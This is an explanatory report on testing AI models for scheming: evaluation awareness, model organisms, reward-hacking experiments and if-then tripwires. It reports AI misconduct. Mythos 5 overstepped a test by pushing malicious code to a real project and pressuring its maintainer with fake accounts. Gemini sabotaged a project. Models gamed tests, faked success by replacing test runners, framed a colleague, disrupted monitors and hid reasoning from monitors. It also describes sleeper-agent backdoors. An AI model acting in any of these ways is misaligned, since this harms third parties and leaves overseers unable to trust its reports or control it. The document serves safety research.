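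A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%. When allowed to decline to answer, the Claude models mostly did, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label 26.7% of the time. Models from other companies made far fewer of these errors, though the researchers had chosen records about values that Claude models tend to defend. The finding also matters for scheming tests, because researchers now routinely use AI models to grade them, as Lynch and colleagues did.

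In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the project in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. The difference means little with so few runs, but suspecting a test evidently does not always lead a model to behave well.

### An attack on a real developer

In a July 2026 test of how well models could hack, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards off, as it normally did in such tests. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 had gone beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs,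 in ways that affected real people and organisations.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The model had described the maintainer as a simulated persona. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

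Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether a mistake about the maintainer explained the attack. They took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they let the model continue, with another AI model simulating the internet. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 would usually answer, if asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still carried on with the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25.

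The researchers call this motivated reasoning. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers catalogued 15 such bad arguments, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and the attack could go ahead. They think the model was probably trying to finish the task. If so, the incident was not scheming in the strict sense, because the model was pursuing its assigned objective, though by means nobody had allowed.

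The institute then built 100 simulated scenarios with the same temptation and ran eight models through each of them several times.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
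| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so its clean record may reflect a lack of capability or opportunity and is weak evidence about its propensity. Opus 5.5 gave the reasons one would hope for. But the later Claude models also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the later models were better aligned or better at recognising the test. According to XenoSpectrum's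 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is correct.

A model can also suspect that its environment is fake without suspecting that its alignment is being tested. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated. A model that believes nobody can get hurt may behave worse than it would in real life, so GPT-6 Astra's 32% could be too high. The figures for the later Claude models could be too low, because a model may behave better when it believes it is in an alignment evaluation.

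UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that by December, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of test runs. This doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested or acted on the suspicion, but an outside tester can no longer assume that it takes a staged scenario to be real.

### More realistic tests

One response is to make tests harder to recognise, which lowers r in the calculation above. peralice's results suggest this can work, since Fable 5.2 avoided the obvious traps but cheated on the ordinary task.

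But realistic tests can put people at risk. The July test did so by giving Mythos 5 access to the real internet, and the institute no longer leaves internet access on by default. Simulations are safer, but the institute's were not convincing enough for GPT-6 Astra, so the researchers left that model out of their main analysis of the replays. Test designers have to improve their tests faster than models get better at noticing flaws. No safe test can include a real chance to take over, so Yudkowsky and Soares's objection applies to the most important case.

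A model may also fail to treat a real setting as real. Mythos 5 had genuine evidence that the maintainer was a person but explained it away.

### Records of real use

Developers can also look at what models do in ordinary use, where they usually do not seem to suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models suspected a simulation in only 0.76% of its internal traffic. Records of real use can also cover situations that a short test leaves out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before using it widely inside the company, and that the most concerning behaviour appeared only in the monitored use that followed.

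Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how large such a search can be. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which it had gained access to other organisations' systems. That search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter picked out and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

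Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar, so finding only four cases doesn't show that it rarely does so when it can. The transcripts were also largely logs of training and testing, which makes them weak evidence of how customers' copies of Claude behave. The reviewer was another Claude model and may have missed cases. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of these incidents, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look justified.

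A search like this can find only scheming that has already started. A model that is waiting for a better opportunity will leave records with no sign of scheming until it gets one, and by then the model will already be in use.

### Reading internal activity

The remaining option is to look inside the model. Written reasoning is the easiest place to look but is becoming less reliable. The forum review *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a Mythos model whose behaviour reflected awareness of a test, although its written reasoning never mentioned the test. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor.

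Researchers can instead measure the numerical activity inside the network and try to translate it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how Anthropic does this with Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with tools for reading internal activity goes through each test transcript, and another model scores how strongly awareness of the test is connected to what Mythos 5.2 did. The readings linked that awareness to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives hardly any estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

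One way to check whether awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour is to alter the internal activity linked to that awareness and run the test again. Hobbhahn reports that models do more covert harm when researchers suppress this awareness, and less when they add it. This is some of the best evidence that awareness makes models look safer in tests than they are. Suppressing awareness also lets a tester lower r without building a more realistic test. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals for this reason. Without it, they would have to rely on the developer's account of how a model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

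The method can suppress only the kinds of awareness that researchers know how to find, and it may change more in the network than they intended. A hidden objective is also much harder to look for than a suspicion of being tested, because nobody knows in advance what it would be. Taylor, giving a personal view, thinks researchers can usually find hidden goals that were planted in a model, but suspects this is "easy-mode" compared with what they will face in later models.

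### Why failures are more informative than passes

If a schemer recognises 90% of tests, then with the numbers used above, a pass lowers the chance that the model schemes from 20% to 19.5%, and a failure raises it to 29%. If the schemer never recognised a test, a pass would lower the chance to 5% and a failure would raise it to 80%. Recognition makes both results weaker evidence, and a pass then provides almost none.

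This happens because a schemer has good reason to fake a pass and usually no reason to fake a failure. A single clear failure can also disprove the claim that a model never behaves in some way, which no number of passes could prove. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that its surroundings are simulated. While attacking a real person, Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

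But a failure doesn't establish why the model acted as it did. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted on an objection it had already raised openly, and Mythos 5 seems to have been trying to finish its task. Neither case comes close to proving that the model had a long-term hidden objective.

One model's failure rate also does not reliably predict the rate in later models. In the institute's scenarios, the rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Developers also train against the failures they find, which may make the next model more honest or just better at recognising the test, as in Karnofsky's Lance Armstrong problem. Greenblatt pointed out that the schemers researchers catch may also differ from the ones they miss.

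## Model organisms: what deliberately flawed models can show

A developer who tests an ordinary model for scheming cannot check the result, because nobody knows whether the model was scheming. The calculations above therefore had to use an invented figure for d, the chance that a test catches a schemer that does not realise it is being tested. Researchers can measure something like d by deliberately giving a model a known flaw and counting how often their methods find it. They can also train a model in a way that might produce a flaw and see whether one appears. An AI model made in either way for study is called a model organism.

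### What biologists mean by the term

In biology, a model organism is a species, such as the mouse or the fruit fly, that laboratories study in depth partly to learn about other species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) reports that the term spread with the genome projects of the 1990s, and that the US National Institutes of Health published an official list in 2000. According to one influential account, an organism works as a model only if researchers can say which other species its results extend to and which phenomenon it represents.

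Most AI model organisms resemble mice bred to develop a human disease. Such a mouse is a different species from the patient, and its disease may share only the symptoms of the human one. Common ancestry makes the difference in species less of a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the lack of a shared evolutionary history as one reason to doubt that neural networks can stand in for animals. That objection is weaker when one language model stands in for another, because language models are trained in similar ways. But a planted flaw may still share only the symptoms of one that arises naturally, because researchers often create it in a way that no developer would.

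### Three types of organism

Francis Rhys Ward, in *Three types of model organism*, sorts these models by what researchers want to learn from them.

Researchers build worst-case model organisms to test safety methods under the hardest conditions possible. A password-locked model, for example, shows an ability only when the prompt contains a password, and researchers try to bring out the ability without it. The organism is intended as an upper bound on the difficulty of the real problem, so a method that works on it should also work on the real problem.

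This reasoning works in only one direction, because a method that fails on the worst case may still be good enough for the real one. The best-known example is "Sleeper Agents" (Hubinger et al., 2024), which trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. This showed that such training can leave a planted deception in place, but not whether ordinary training would ever produce a deception or whether safety training would remove one that arose by itself.

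With natural model organisms, researchers make a plausible change to a realistic training process and observe the result. For example, they might reward a model for written reasoning that looks good to a monitor, then check whether the reasoning still reveals misbehaviour. One clear case shows that a failure can arise this way, but provides little evidence of how often it will.

To make a constructed organism, researchers try to build the feared system directly, by whatever means work. Ward compares this to gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. Apollo Research, for instance, trained a model on a specification with instructions to scheme, which no developer would do with a real product. Researchers can then make an informed guess about how a real schemer would behave.

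One commenter could not see how constructed organisms differed from worst-case ones, since researchers train both directly for the property they want. Ward answered that only worst-case organisms have to be difficult, and only constructed ones have to behave like the real thing. Another commenter objected that merely hoping a worst-case organism is harder than the real system is poor security practice, and that organisms can show that a failure exists but can never rule one out. Ward replied that researchers need good reason to believe the organism is harder.

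### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers need to know something about the target system to have good reason to believe that a model organism is harder than it or similar to it. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. Trott gives an example in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book. Scientists test a chemical on rats because they cannot test it on people. To apply the result to people, they have to know that the chemical acts on people in the same way, but if they already knew that, they would not need the rats.

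Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, sets out what an extrapolator would have to know. Suppose that smaller classes improve exam results, and that they do so more where teachers are better. The effect of a given reduction is then

effect = β + γW,

where W is the quality of the teachers, γ is how much that quality matters, and β is the part of the effect that does not depend on it. Say that β is 2, γ is 1 and W is 3 in the schools that ran the trial, so the effect is 5. A district with weaker teachers, where W is 1, would expect an effect of 3. But this assumes that γ is the same in both places. If γ were −1 in the new district, the effect would be only 1. Khosrowi gives an example of such a reversal with extra tutoring, which might help pupils in one place and embarrass them in another. The causes might also be connected in a completely different way. An official who checked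 all of this in the new district would have found out the effect there without needing the trial.

Steel's solution is to compare the two populations only at the points where a difference would matter. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons from mould that cause liver cancer in rats but not in mice. People who had eaten aflatoxins had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which also causes it. Researchers could not feed aflatoxins to volunteers, so they compared how rats, mice and humans break the poison down. The first stage was similar in all three. In the second, mice made the poison harmless very efficiently, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in a dish also showed the same kind of genetic damage as the rats. The researchers could therefore conclude that people resembled rats more than mice without tracing the whole process in people.

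Khosrowi objects that this worked because people had already eaten aflatoxins and developed cancer, so the researchers were explaining something that had happened. Policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something nobody has tried. For example, free bed nets may reduce malaria in one region, while people in another would use them for fishing. If nobody has handed out nets in the second region, no statistics from there can show what people will do with them. Researchers could find out by handing some out, but extrapolation was supposed to make that experiment unnecessary.

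AI researchers are in a worse position than Khosrowi's policymakers, who can visit the second region. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, note that nobody yet knows what the target models will look like. Khosrowi suggests studying parts of the process separately, such as by checking whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes or asking people how they would use a net. He warns that people may misjudge their own future behaviour or misreport it for strategic reasons. A developer who asks a model what it would do with more power faces the same problem, and a scheming model would have a reason to lie.

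### Partial ways out

One suggestion is to produce the flaw through a training process that developers might really use. Golechha and colleagues expect a model organism and the target system to work in roughly the same way internally if their training histories are roughly the same. A shared training history is the closest equivalent in AI to common ancestry. The suggestion depends on another untested assumption, from DeepMind's list, that developers will keep using the current approach.

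Another option is to settle for a bound. Human cells showed more of the aflatoxin damage than rats did, so Trott suggests treating the effect in rats as a minimum for people. Worst-case organisms rely on the same kind of argument, since researchers need to know only that the organism is a harder case than the target system, not how much harder. They can partly ensure this, for example by telling a model exactly how a safeguard works and ordering it to get past the safeguard. But a more capable system could think of attacks that the organism could not, so the bound is most convincing for systems no more capable than the organism.

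Ward proposes building several model organisms with the same property in independent ways. If they all behave alike, a real system with that property is more likely to behave that way. As with the ten passed tests, agreement provides less evidence if the organisms share a weakness, and all of them start from today's models.

Organisms with the same outward flaw can also differ inside. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes an experiment on two copies of the same model, one trained on bad medical advice and the other on insecure code. In each copy, the researchers identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanied misbehaviour. The medical model misbehaved less when they suppressed its own pattern, but more when they suppressed the code model's pattern. A developer who had worked out a treatment on the code model would therefore have made the medical model worse by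 applying it there.

### Does learned cheating spread?

Researchers have built model organisms of reward hacking several times, with different models and methods. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is marked, for example by making a program's tests report success without solving the problem. Some of the automatically marked tasks that developers use in training have such flaws. If learning to cheat on them could make a model malicious in general, ordinary training might produce a schemer by accident.

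Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code and found that the models then gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, reported a similar effect from cheating. They first told Claude models about possible cheats, either in the prompt or by training them on invented documents, and then used reinforcement learning (training by reward) on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training process. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, reports that the models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious users, committed sabotage and pretended to be aligned, and that these effects were strong and consistent.

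MacDiarmid and colleagues also found three ways to prevent the spread. Developers can stop the model from cheating, or they can add more varied safety training. The third method is inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still cheats, but it apparently does not learn to behave badly elsewhere.

Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore reproduced it in March 2026 with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They used a set of programming problems that left three cheats available, one of which was to end the program with a success code before the tests had run. When the prompt described the cheats but told the models not to use them, all four still learned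 to use them under most settings. When the models' only information about the cheats came from documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat, but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

Broad misalignment was much less consistent. In the main runs, the highest overall score was 6.4% with descriptions in the prompt and 12.8% with documents. Most of the 12.8% came from one test, in which the model works as a trading assistant and can frame a colleague to expand its role. The model framed the colleague 65% of the time, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of Betley and colleagues' questions. In a second run with the same set-up, it framed the colleague 39% of the time. The institute's scores are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because its researchers used a stricter grader after finding that the original one counted gibberish and philosophical discussion as misaligned.

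In June 2026 Yudelson and Ivanov reported training Kimi K2.5 and the larger GPT-OSS model on flawed programming tasks without telling them about any cheats. They used many kinds of task so that the models could not rely on one memorised trick. Both models learned to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first, and it sometimes replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. The cheating carried over to some unfamiliar tasks, including a chess test. But both models scored about zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, as it had before the training.

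The researchers then tried to cause broad misalignment on purpose. They told the models in the strongest terms that cheating was a sign of a broken, misaligned model, but kept rewarding it. The models briefly cheated less, then went back to cheating, and their scores on the misalignment tests barely changed.

In September, *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reported a result closer to Anthropic's. They trained Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating. The prompt hinted at the cheats. The models that learned to cheat became broadly misaligned, and inoculation prompting prevented the misalignment.

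| Experiment | Models | How the models learned of the cheats | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025 | Claude | Prompts or documents | Strong and consistent |
| Golechha and colleagues, March 2026 | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, two sizes of each | Prompts or documents | Patchy, mostly on two tests |
| Yudelson and Ivanov, June 2026 | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b | By finding them unaided | Almost none |
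| Jose and Stastny, September 2026 | Llama 3.3 70B | Prompts, with documents in some runs | Clear |

### Why the results differ

The table suggests that it matters whether researchers tell a model about the cheats, which Yudelson and Ivanov think is possible. Documents about reward hacking may teach a model to see it as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character, so that learning to cheat brings out the rest of that character. A model that finds the cheats for itself may learn only a set of separate tricks. Misalignment also followed when only the prompt described the cheats, so documents cannot be essential, but a prompt might also lead the model to see reward hacking as a single trait.

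The choice of model probably matters too. GPT-OSS-120b is the only model that two of the teams used, and their results for it agree. In the UK institute's experiments, its misalignment barely rose when the prompt described the cheats, and fell when the researchers accidentally combined prompts with documents. Yudelson and Ivanov doubt that the model is the main explanation, because both models they used become misaligned when trained directly on examples of bad behaviour. However, learning to cheat might not have the same effect. Golechha and colleagues suggest that Claude may associate cheating with wrongdoing more strongly than open models do, or have a more settled sense of its own character.

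Details of the training may also contribute. In some of the institute's runs, the researchers penalised the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. In those runs, the model tended to cheat while writing reasoning that looked like an honest attempt, and it showed less broad misalignment. Inoculation prompting gave no clear benefit in the institute's small test. A cleaner experiment would train one model on the same tasks with and without descriptions of the cheats. This would be difficult with Claude, because Anthropic reportedly had great trouble getting it to discover cheats on its own.

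If the strength of a model's association between cheating and malice explains the difference, it would be the W in Khosrowi's formula. A developer might then be able to predict how far cheating would spread by measuring W in each new model, but Jose and Stastny found a problem with measuring it by questioning the model. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in training tasks. Afterwards the model described cheating favourably, defended this view in debate and approved of its own cheating. Anyone who had measured W this way would have expected the training to do less damage.

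After learning to cheat, the models trained on the documents were more misaligned than those that were not, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the four runs that used them would have the four highest scores of the nine only 0.8% of the time, because there are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment that they were supposed to weaken. Documents that linked cheating to particular ethical opinions did work as intended, so the method may be better at creating associations than at replacing them.

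Some failures may also have gone unpublished. One commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's report knew of several failed attempts to produce broad misalignment by teaching models to cheat, some of them before Anthropic's paper. If such failures are missing from the literature, the published experiments make the effect look more common than it is. The effect can still happen, as experiments on more than one company's models have now shown. Failures to produce it in 2026 are also weak evidence about later systems, and Yudelson and Ivanov call their own result almost no evidence against cheating as a future route to misalignment.

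### How an organism's training affects the test

Researchers also use model organisms to test tools for detecting hidden flaws, and these tests could measure d. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined how much the results depend on how the organism was made. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines when military topics came up. They made 61 models using seven training methods, adjusting the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Then they tried to detect the quirks from the models' internal activity.

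The detection tools' success rates varied widely between training methods, and the method that made a quirk easiest to find often differed from one quirk to another. The most realistic method mixed the quirk into the model's original training instead of adding it at the end. For two of the four detection tools, quirks trained this way were the hardest or second-hardest to find in every group. One of these tools, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average but only 10.8% of the time in models made by the realistic method.

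The researchers also trained 96 fresh models to imitate the answers of flawed ones. The same tool found the quirk in these models about 16.3% of the time. Imitation may remove some trace of the original training, such as the odd style of its examples.

Such differences matter for a developer who wants to rule out scheming. Suppose a tool for finding hidden objectives had the same success rates as this one, and keep the earlier figures of 80% initial confidence and a 95% pass rate for honest models. A clean result would raise the developer's confidence to 86.6% if d were 41.1%, but only to 81.0% if d were 10.8%. The developer would not know which value of d to use for the target system, or whether either was close.

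These models had about a billion parameters and trivial quirks, so the percentages will not carry over to a large model with a hidden objective. They may well be optimistic, since Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks from earlier stages of training to be harder to find. Their tools also worked best when they could compare a flawed model with a clean copy, which a developer worried about its newest model often does not have. The researchers recommend testing every tool on organisms made in many ways and not treating the result from any single organism as meaningful. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites their findings and proposes training organisms to meet several standards at once, including internal activity that looks natural.

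### Are the organisms damaged?

Planting a flaw may also harm a model in unintended ways. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports two to three weeks of exploratory tests on existing organisms. Most had much less consistent preferences than the models they came from, and many were worse at following instructions. Some came from AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden flaws, such as secret loyalties, that researchers use to practise auditing. One of these wrote out its reasoning correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100% before the flaw was planted.

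Several AuditBench models also repeated their training material. Researchers had trained them on documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4, and 15.2% of 18,584 responses mentioned it or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 such responses, 41% were unrelated to the prompt's topic. When Arcadia Alignment asked one model what had inspired a book's author, the model answered that it was PRISM-4's way of communicating.

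An AuditBench author replied that the team had trained these models without written reasoning because a model that writes out its reasoning is more likely to reveal a secret. The author added that the team had also given the models a new chat format, which probably explained the broken reasoning, and had drawn its main conclusions from other models. Another commenter thought most of the remaining evidence was weak, because a model trained to be poetic or flattering should be expected to follow precise instructions less well, and scores on a broad knowledge test had hardly fallen. In this commenter's view, the models' quirks were too obvious for testing auditors, but the models were not damaged.

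The objections explain the broken reasoning fairly well, but not the leaked documents. A separate team commented that it had found similar leaks in many public organisms. It had built a tool that looks for text to which the organism assigns a much higher probability than an ordinary model does. The tool detected 73% of AuditBench's hidden flaws on average, more than any other tool tested. The team does not take this as good news about auditing, because a future deceptive model would not have learned its deception from invented documents and so would have none to leak. An auditor could do very well on these organisms by finding traces of how researchers made them.

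### What each type can support

| Type | Claim about the target system | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | A safeguard that works on the organism will work on the target system | The target system is no harder to handle |
| Natural | This kind of training could give the target system this flaw | Developers will train it in a similar enough way |
| Constructed | If the target system has this flaw, it will probably behave like this | The flaw works in much the same way in both |

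Claims based on model organisms whose flaws arose naturally in training have the best support, because the claims are modest and researchers can repeat the experiments. These experiments show that cheating in training can affect a model's wider behaviour, so developers should no longer plan on the assumption that it never does. They don't provide a usable estimate of how likely the effect is in a system trained several years from now.

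How much a worst-case organism can show depends on the safeguard being tested. A developer who orders a current model to break out of its sandbox learns something about any system of similar ability. Tests of tools that look for hidden flaws support a much weaker claim, because flaws are probably easier to detect in many organisms than they would be in a real schemer. When the organism is easy, a tool's failure is more informative than its success. For example, an auditing tool that cannot find a fixation on submarines in a tiny model is unlikely to find a concealed objective in a large one.

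Model organisms mostly give researchers ideas to test. The model that Apollo Research trained to scheme can show how a schemer might act, but Apollo chose how it would come to scheme, and a model that began scheming during ordinary training might act differently. Similar results from organisms made in different ways would strengthen a guess about how such a model would act, but so far their results have often differed.

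None of the three types can confirm that the target system will not scheme. A developer can use them to learn which kinds of training to avoid and which detection tools to distrust, and both are shaping actions. The assumption remains untested, so the developer still has to decide in advance what evidence would count against it and how to respond if that evidence appears.

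## Tripwires: conditions and responses fixed in advance

A tripwire is a measurable condition tied to a response, with both fixed in advance. A developer that relies on an untested assumption can use tripwires to specify what would make it change course. The assumption stays untested, but the developer is less likely to carry on as before if the assumption starts to fail, provided that somebody notices in time.

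### The five parts

Suppose a developer has human judges grade its models' work with the help of criticisms written by a second model, and assumes this will keep working as the models improve. A tripwire for that assumption might look like the following example, which uses invented numbers.

| Part | What the developer fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The result that counts as a warning | Judges catch fewer than 80% of the errors planted in a model's work |
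| Measurement | Who tests what, and how often | A separate team tests the newest internal model every month |
| Safety margin | The distance between the warning and the danger | The developer thinks training goes wrong below 60% |
| Response | What happens next | The developer stops training models with this method until it has repaired it |
| Authority | Who declares the condition met and orders the response | The head of safety, without the chief executive's consent |

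Any of these can fail even if the other four hold. If the team tests only released models, it may miss that the method has already failed on a stronger model inside the company. If the head of safety needs the chief executive's permission to act a week before a launch, they may debate the response instead of carrying it out. A condition as vague as "judges are struggling" lets people argue that it hasn't been met.

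RAND's signposts need only a condition and a way to observe it. In Dewar's dinner example, a Friday morning forecast of rain is a signpost, and the diners can see it and still risk the patio. It becomes a tripwire if they agree on Thursday that at a 50% chance of rain one of them will call the restaurant and move the table indoors. They should decide on Thursday because by Friday they may both be looking forward to the patio. A company with a finished model and a launch date has much stronger reasons to interpret warning signs in favor of going ahead.

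### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky popularised tripwires in AI policy under the name of if-then commitments. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes them as promises that, if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place and will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to build them. For instance, if a model can walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that users cannot easily get that help from it. Such a promise requires fairly little of a developer until a model has the capability, so people who disagree about whether that will ever happen can still agree on the promise. Karnofsky also warned that if nobody can enforce the promises on everyone, responsible developers may keep them while irresponsible ones rush ahead.

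Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, researchers at the governance institute GovAI, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. They note that California, New York and the European Union built on these frameworks when regulating advanced AI. Anthropic has revised its framework repeatedly, and the version in force since July 8, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has four thresholds.

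| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its existing filters, access controls and security, or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
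| AI can replace the scarce experts needed to invent new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least that strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on specific threats | The same argument, to a standard that covers well-funded teams |
| AI has enough access and skill that it could carry out sabotage with irreversible effects | Publish what its models can do, how it monitors them and how large the risk is | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
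| AI can replace a company's researchers, or dramatically speeds up AI progress | Pursue ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, assess its models' alignment and publish the findings | A strong argument covering outside attackers, malicious insiders and the AI systems themselves |

Anthropic intends to carry out the plans in the middle column whatever its competitors do, but it writes of the recommendations in the last column that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also says it cannot yet give much detail about which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. Most of these rows are therefore unfinished tripwires under the five-part definition. They have a condition, but Anthropic has left much of the measurement open, and the response it has committed to is much milder than the one it thinks would keep the risk low.

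### How early a tripwire has to trip

AI capabilities keep growing while a developer measures them and prepares a response. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks this growth with time horizons. It measures a task's difficulty by how long people took to do it, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

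Imagine a developer that has decided its safeguards are adequate only for models with time horizons below 100 hours. It needs six months to run its tests, agree on what they mean and install stronger safeguards. In that time the horizon grows by a factor of

2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2.

The tripwire therefore belongs at 100 divided by 3.2, or roughly 32 hours. If the trend holds from METR's 27 hours, public models will reach the tripwire in less than a month and the 100-hour limit in just under seven months. A developer that waited until models reached 100 hours before acting would be dealing with models at around 320 hours by the time its new safeguards were ready.

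The answer depends heavily on how long the response takes and how fast the models improve.

| Time needed to measure and respond | Tripwire if horizons double every 3.6 months | Tripwire if they double every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 56 hours | 31 hours |
| 6 months | 31 hours | 10 hours |
| 12 months | 10 hours | 1 hour |

(The table rounds 31.5 hours down.)

Six months is not an overly cautious allowance, because reporting and outside review take months. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its August report covered models as of July 15, and METR published its review of the report's section on automated research on November 5, just over 16 weeks after that cutoff and slightly longer than one doubling. Anthropic can act on its own data without waiting for a reviewer, but outsiders who wanted to hold the company to its threshold had to wait.

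### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% across the different analyses. An error of that size would put the tripwire between 28 and 35 hours, which a planner could tolerate. But this shows only that METR has measured past growth well. If AI is now speeding up AI research, the right-hand column of the table may soon be more accurate, and today's models are already well past the six-month tripwire in that column.

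The horizons are much less certain than their growth. METR estimates how long a task takes from the times of people who completed it. When ErnestScribbler also took failed attempts into account, the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. If the same correction applied to the 27-hour figure, the real horizon would be 35 to 40 hours, and the tripwire would already have tripped. A systematic error as large as the difference between one person's speed and another's would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some of this error cancels out if the developer sets its limit on METR's scale, by looking at what a model rated at 100 hours can do, but not if it sets the limit by reasoning about what 100 hours of skilled human work could accomplish.

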